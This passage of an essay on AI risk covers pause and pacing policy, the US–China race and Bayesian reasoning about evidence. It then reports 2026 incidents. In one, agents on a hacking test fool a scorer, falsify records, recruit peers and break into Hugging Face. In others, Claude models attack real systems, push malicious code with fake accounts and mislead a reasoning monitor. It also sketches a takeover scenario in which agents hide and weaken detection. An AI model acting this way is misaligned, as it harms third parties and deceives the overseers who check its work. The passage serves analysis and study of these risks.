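wolajacy's own account of chips supports them. Growiec and Prettner put the long-run improvement in computing at 20–30% a year. At 25%, the same computation would cost a tenth as much after about ten years, so a later generation could restart the work with far less money. A collapse in investment could still cost a decade or more, and many people now alive would die in that time. That is a serious cost, but it is the cost of a delay, and people can weigh it against the reduction in risk. wolajacy's argument is strongest for someone who thinks safety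 research would also stop during a pause.

### Four proposals

| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would restrict | When development could go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | MIRI | The size of training runs, and research leading towards superintelligence | When scientists agree that people can build it safely |
| Pause, then negotiate | AI Futures Project | All AI research and development, as soon as possible | Under an agreement with China, or slowly if talks fail |
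| Pacing by law | Amodei | Models that fail safety requirements, and the use of new models to build better ones | Throughout, at a controlled speed |
| No new restraint | Andreessen, Sacks | Nothing beyond existing law | Throughout |

MIRI published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would track AI chips to enforce the limit. People could keep using existing AI. *The Problem* says scientific agreement is the minimum condition for lifting such a halt. A halt is the natural policy for someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but a person with a p(doom) of 10% could also support it if they count future generations.

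The AI Futures Project considers MIRI's draft one acceptable form of agreement. Lifland says the group would start with a pause, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

Amodei bases his proposed law on five principles.

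1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government and the companies control the overall pace of frontier AI.

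The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company meant to use it only internally. Lifland supports the first three principles and the power to block models, but he would rather control the pace by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, which an inspector can measure. He expects disputes over whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

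"Pacing" is also a vague word. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing how fast AI develops and speeding up whenever society is comfortable with the safeguards. He prefers this to a pause, which he thinks could leave a country worse off when it restarted. But he complains that nobody has settled how pacing would work, so its supporters can promise too much and its opponents can attack plans that nobody has proposed. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, adds that the extra time would suit the leading companies strategically, even if they are sincere about pacing.

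Supporters of the fourth proposal argue that existing law is enough, or that new rules would slow the United States down and protect large companies from competition. As the White House's AI adviser, Sacks favoured a light federal standard that would override stricter state laws. In 2025 his allies in Congress tried to block state regulation of AI without passing any federal rules in its place. Amodei publicly opposed the attempt.

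Both sides have put money into elections. Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who oppose strict state rules on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Because each company would gain or lose from the rules, the donations are evidence of how much the donors care about them, but not of who is right about the risk.

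### How much delay pacing would bring

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of Amodei's plan voluntarily. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's group estimated how much the 14-day wait, and the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law, would delay two milestones.

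| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

Delaying the training run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the improvements when the run starts.

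Research also continues during a waiting period, but with the previous model, so researchers' tools are always a few weeks or months out of date. This is probably why the rule would delay the first milestone by about one waiting period, even though it would apply to many models in a row. The second milestone would be delayed longer because AI would be doing more of the research by then, so older tools would slow the research more.

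The estimates rest on generous assumptions. The estimate for the 60–90-day wait assumes it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day estimate assumes the rule lasts throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Each figure is also the median of a wide range of possible delays.

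A two-month delay adds very little time if alignment needs many more years, as Lifland believes. But it would also do little harm. About 0.12% of the world's population dies in two months. Even if AI would have saved all of them, the delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to about 9.88%.

### The China argument

Amodei opposes a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the world would get superintelligence anyway, under a government he trusts less. The same objection could apply to pacing. Mowshowitz reports, and agrees with, Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Both men support bills that would tighten controls on AI chips. Amodei also wants the two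 countries to cooperate on safety, and he has welcomed their agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Whether the answer works depends on the length of the delay. A lead of several months can cover a two-month delay. Lifland thinks the lead is far shorter than the many years that alignment requires, and concludes that the United States will probably have to reach an agreement with China.

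The argument also depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose the United States is certain to finish first if it rushes. Slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe by two-fifths but creates a 30% chance of losing to a Chinese developer that rushes. Let a good outcome under American leadership be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0.

| Risk if developers rush | Risk if they slow down | Value of a Chinese victory without catastrophe | Expected value of rushing | Expected value of slowing down |
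|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Rushing is much better if the risk is 10%, but slowing down is slightly better if it is 50%, because a misaligned superintelligence would be just as deadly whichever country built it. Someone who considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction would still rush at 50%.

In all three rows, an agreement that both countries kept would be better than rushing, because the United States would get the lower risk without the danger of losing. China would have the same reason to want one. The hard part is making sure neither side cheats, which is why MIRI's draft relies heavily on tracking chips.

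### An accelerationist case for pacing

An accelerationist can support pacing without being very worried about extinction. Rao (2026) sums up his view in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* with a slogan: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." This adapts a military saying, which means that people who move carefully finish sooner because they make fewer mistakes.

A serious accident could lead frightened governments to ban much more than Amodei proposes. Suppose an accelerationist thinks there is a 30% chance of a disaster that would lead to a three-year ban, and that pacing would delay AI by six months but lower the chance to 10%. Pacing would prevent an average of 0.2 × 3 years of delay, or a little over seven months, while causing six. It would cause more delay than it prevented if it did little to prevent accidents, or if a law meant to slow AI for six months stayed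 in force for ten years. Accelerationists who distrust governments will find the second possibility easy to believe.

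## What the observed behaviour of AI systems can settle

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into the computers of several real organisations. People who disagree about AI risk can compare these incidents with what they had predicted.

Doomers predict that training will give AI systems aims nobody chose, and that capable systems will gather access and resources to pursue them. Carlsmith thought some systems might well do this, but he expected small accidents to come first as a warning. Accelerationists differ on this. Andreessen described AI as code that people own and control, which implies that attacks nobody ordered are unlikely. The e/acc founders called alignment "reliability engineering", which allows for faults but implies that engineers can fix them.

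### How much an observation should change a belief

Take two simplified views of AI. On the grim view, systems trained by present methods will do serious harm in pursuit of aims nobody chose. On the mild view, they have ordinary faults that engineers can fix. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new observation on the odds that the grim view is true:

odds after = odds before × P(observation, if grim) / P(observation, if mild).

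Suppose Clara thinks the grim view is 80% likely to be true, or odds of 4 to 1, and Dev thinks it is 10% likely, or 1 to 9. They learn that AI agents have attacked a company nobody asked them to attack. If both think this was three times as likely to happen if the grim view is true as if it is false, Clara's odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%, and Dev's to 1 to 3, or 25%.

| | Clara | Dev | Gap |
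|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Both think the attack three times likelier on the grim view | 92% | 25% | 67 points |
| Both think it equally likely on either view | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Only Clara thinks it three times likelier on the grim view | 92% | 10% | 82 points |

An event that both views predicted equally well doesn't change anyone's mind, however alarming it is. Clara and Dev can also disagree more after learning the same facts, as in the last row, where Dev thinks a badly designed test would have led to the attack whichever view was true. Much of the argument about the 2026 incidents is about whether he is right about the test.

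### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest outside account of the largest incident is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions.

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. An estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but one with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a software store they all used, and it asked the others for ideas. More than 50 agents were posting within a few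 hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they set out to fool the scorer. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to find out how the scorer worked or to falsify their transcripts. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

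Hundreds of agents divided up this work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent tried them, so recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer. Although one agent had a very large budget remaining, it wrote "Sacrifice rational" after concluding that its chance of passing was already near zero.

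The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents targeted the platform because it might hold records of earlier attempts at the test, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack. The investigators had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. By its count, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, and 66 cited logins and computing resources more generally.

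Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. The agent that had found the login details vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access, because it considered this manipulative. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, though the ones they found were small tests. The agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, as opposed to deceiving the scorer.

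All this fits the idea of instrumental convergence well. The agents were only trying to pass a test, yet they gathered login details, computing resources and allies to do it. Their behaviour also supports the doomers' expectation that copies of a model would cooperate. The evidence for self-preservation is weaker, because some agents gave up their own runs to help the others. Nothing in the transcripts suggests that the agents had a long-term aim beyond the test.

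Doomers and centrists had both thought an incident like this fairly likely, so it gives neither group much reason to revise its view of the other's estimates. It is stronger evidence against Andreessen's picture of AI as a tool under its owner's control.

OpenAI's earlier actions are relevant to the centrists' hope that companies will learn from small accidents. Agents were already leaving each other messages through the same software in late June. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused a number of tests, fixed a security flaw, wiped the messages and restarted on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again a day later.

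The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. About 95% of the agents were copies of a model that the investigators could not run themselves. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal prototype not intended for release. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators also relied on to read most of the material. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded two questions that matter a great deal to doomers and centrists: how training produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

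### Claude's intrusions during tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in prompted Anthropic to search about 481 million of its own transcripts. It found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left a connection open.

| | OpenAI's agents | Claude models |
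|---|---|---|
| Agents in each attack | About 700 | One at a time |
| Cooperation between agents | Extensive | None |
| View of the target | Real, and outside the task | Usually part of a simulation |
| Tampering with records | Yes, mainly to fool the scorer | None found |
| Apparent motive | To learn how to cheat on the test | To complete the exercise |

Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

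Anthropic later changed its mind after rerunning the model from various points in the transcript with the evidence altered. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly. A model's own explanation of its behaviour is therefore weak evidence about its motives. It can also mislead a monitor. In an Anthropic test, Mythos 5's reasoning led an AI monitor that reads models' reasoning to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

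Another Claude model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that part of the exercise, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it tested Mythos 5 and deliberately allowed it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

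Newer Claude models have behaved better. When Anthropic recreated the kind of exercise that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may be better at detecting tests.

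The improvement alone can't show which explanation is right. If better training had a 70% chance of producing such a fall, and so did better recognition of tests, then by Bayes' rule the fall doesn't change the odds between them. Researchers need an observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as how the models behave when nothing suggests a test. Anthropic did find that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which gives some support to better training as the explanation. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour in the recreated exercise may be a poor guide to what they would do in the real world.

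### Findings that support both sides

Anthropic publishes regular assessments of the danger from its models. In August 2026 it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

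Nearly everyone expects current models to be too weak to end civilisation, so the low rating should not change anyone's estimate much. The reason for the rating matters more, because good safeguards might keep working on somewhat stronger models, but protection that comes from a model's weakness disappears as the model improves. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check its claims against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither.

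OpenAI provided a different kind of evidence in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

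A doomer can point out that one of the world's leading AI companies trained a new model and still did not get the behaviour it wanted. A centrist can reply that the tests caught the problem and led the company to give up a planned release. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The episode supports the centrist if the developers removed the causes of the bad behaviour, and the doomer if they only produced a model that passes the tests. The model would be likely to score well on the tests in either case.

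The third finding concerns whether alignment training works outside the situations that developers train on. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who is on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, said that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports the doomers' claim that good behaviour in training is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. But Lindsey's claim allows for exceptions, and Kutasov and colleagues had found some training that did carry over to very different situations. If researchers can learn what distinguishes the successes from the failures, they may be able to solve the problem with more time.

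### How people read the incidents

Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, draws a conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that doomers would recognise, though she gives no p(doom). She judges that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and expects them to be capable of it within about six months. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect the group. She worries most that later groups will hide better, so this may have been the last clear warning.

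Cotra's "50%" compares how severe two kinds of behaviour are and is not the probability of a takeover. The second half of the distance could also be much harder than the first. The agents at Hugging Face spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, while a hidden operation would have to stay hidden from people actively looking for it. Cotra replies that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people and could easily have done so.

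In the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong editor gave a more traditional doomer reading, writing that what the investigators observed "was already predicted long ago". The editor admitted not having predicted the details, such as agents recruiting one another for sacrifices. This limits how much credit the theory deserves, because a general forecast that capable systems will cheat and deceive fits many different events, and any one of them supports it less than it would support a precise forecast.

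Anthropic's reading is closer to the centrist position. It calls its own incidents serious but does not think they show a new kind of misalignment, and it believes proper isolation of the tests by its partner would have prevented them. It also thinks Claude should behave well when other protections fail, and says the difficulty of testing for this is one reason to slow down. The Hugging Face break-in had helped persuade Amodei to support slowing down.

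Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos is more relaxed. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he describes the break-in as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that established principles of computer security still decide the outcome. He sees the same lesson in Anthropic's disclosure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the announcement reflected a real worry or marketing, and includes the argument that neither company's incidents would have happened without prompting. Neither source supports e/acc, but both explain the events without attributing dangerous ambitions to AI.

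The test's design supports part of this explanation. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, and many of them had tasks that nobody could complete honestly. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. A commenter on LessWrong argued that giving models impossible tasks is one of the most reliable ways to make them cheat, and that developers should stop using ExploitGym.

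But OpenAI's instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw in the assigned program, so prompting explains why they were hacking but not why they attacked Hugging Face. Companies also give ordinary agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. Better isolation would have stopped these attacks, but researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that security controls alone won't prevent similar ones as agents improve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI developers, so the problem isn't confined to two companies.

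### Whether anyone can test the doomers' claim

Some people who think well of today's models still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a typical human would want, but he was still very worried about future alignment.

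*Returning to ARC*, an essay on the prospects of AI safety research, explains how both could be true. Methods for monitoring and restraining AI may stop working once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and many methods might fail together before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related limitations, including that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

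Opponents such as Andreessen object that doomers have made their theory untestable, because they count misbehaviour as evidence and dismiss good behaviour.

Under Bayes' rule, if seeing misbehaviour would raise a person's estimate that the grim view is true, not seeing it must lower that estimate. Suppose Clara gives the grim view a probability of 80%. She thinks the chance of misbehaviour in a given year is 90% if the grim view is true and 60% if the mild view is true. Seeing misbehaviour should raise her estimate to 86%, and a year without it should lower her estimate to 50%. She may reasonably treat misbehaviour as only slight support because she expected it anyway, but she must then treat its absence as a serious problem for her view.

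If models can recognise tests, good results are weaker evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would behave well too. Clara could then give good results little weight, provided she had decided to do so before seeing them. Researchers would need other evidence, such as what happens inside a model. A model's written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence, as Pachocki reported of OpenAI's models and Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2.

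Nobody can safely test the doomers' conclusion, or its opposite, on a real superintelligence. The earlier steps of their argument are easier to test, because developers can check whether models do things nobody asked for, seek access they do not need or cooperate against instructions. In 2026, some models did all of these.

To test whether safety methods keep working as models improve, developers could also finalise a method on one generation of models and apply it unchanged to the next. Suppose the method has a 30% chance of failing at each new generation on the grim view and a 5% chance on the mild view. The chance of five successes in a row is then 17% (0.7⁵) on the grim view and 77% (0.95⁵) on the mild one. After five successes, Clara's estimate should fall from 80% to about 46%.

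Yudkowsky could reply that the methods will fail when an AI first becomes able to take over, however well they worked before. Five earlier successes would then be equally likely on both views, and Clara should stay at 80%. But on that view, today's failures are equally weak evidence of what will happen at that point. They support only the earlier steps of his argument, such as the claim that developers do not choose an AI's aims, which many centrists already accept. This helps to explain why the forecasters who argued for two months in 2023 found so few observations that would narrow their disagreement.
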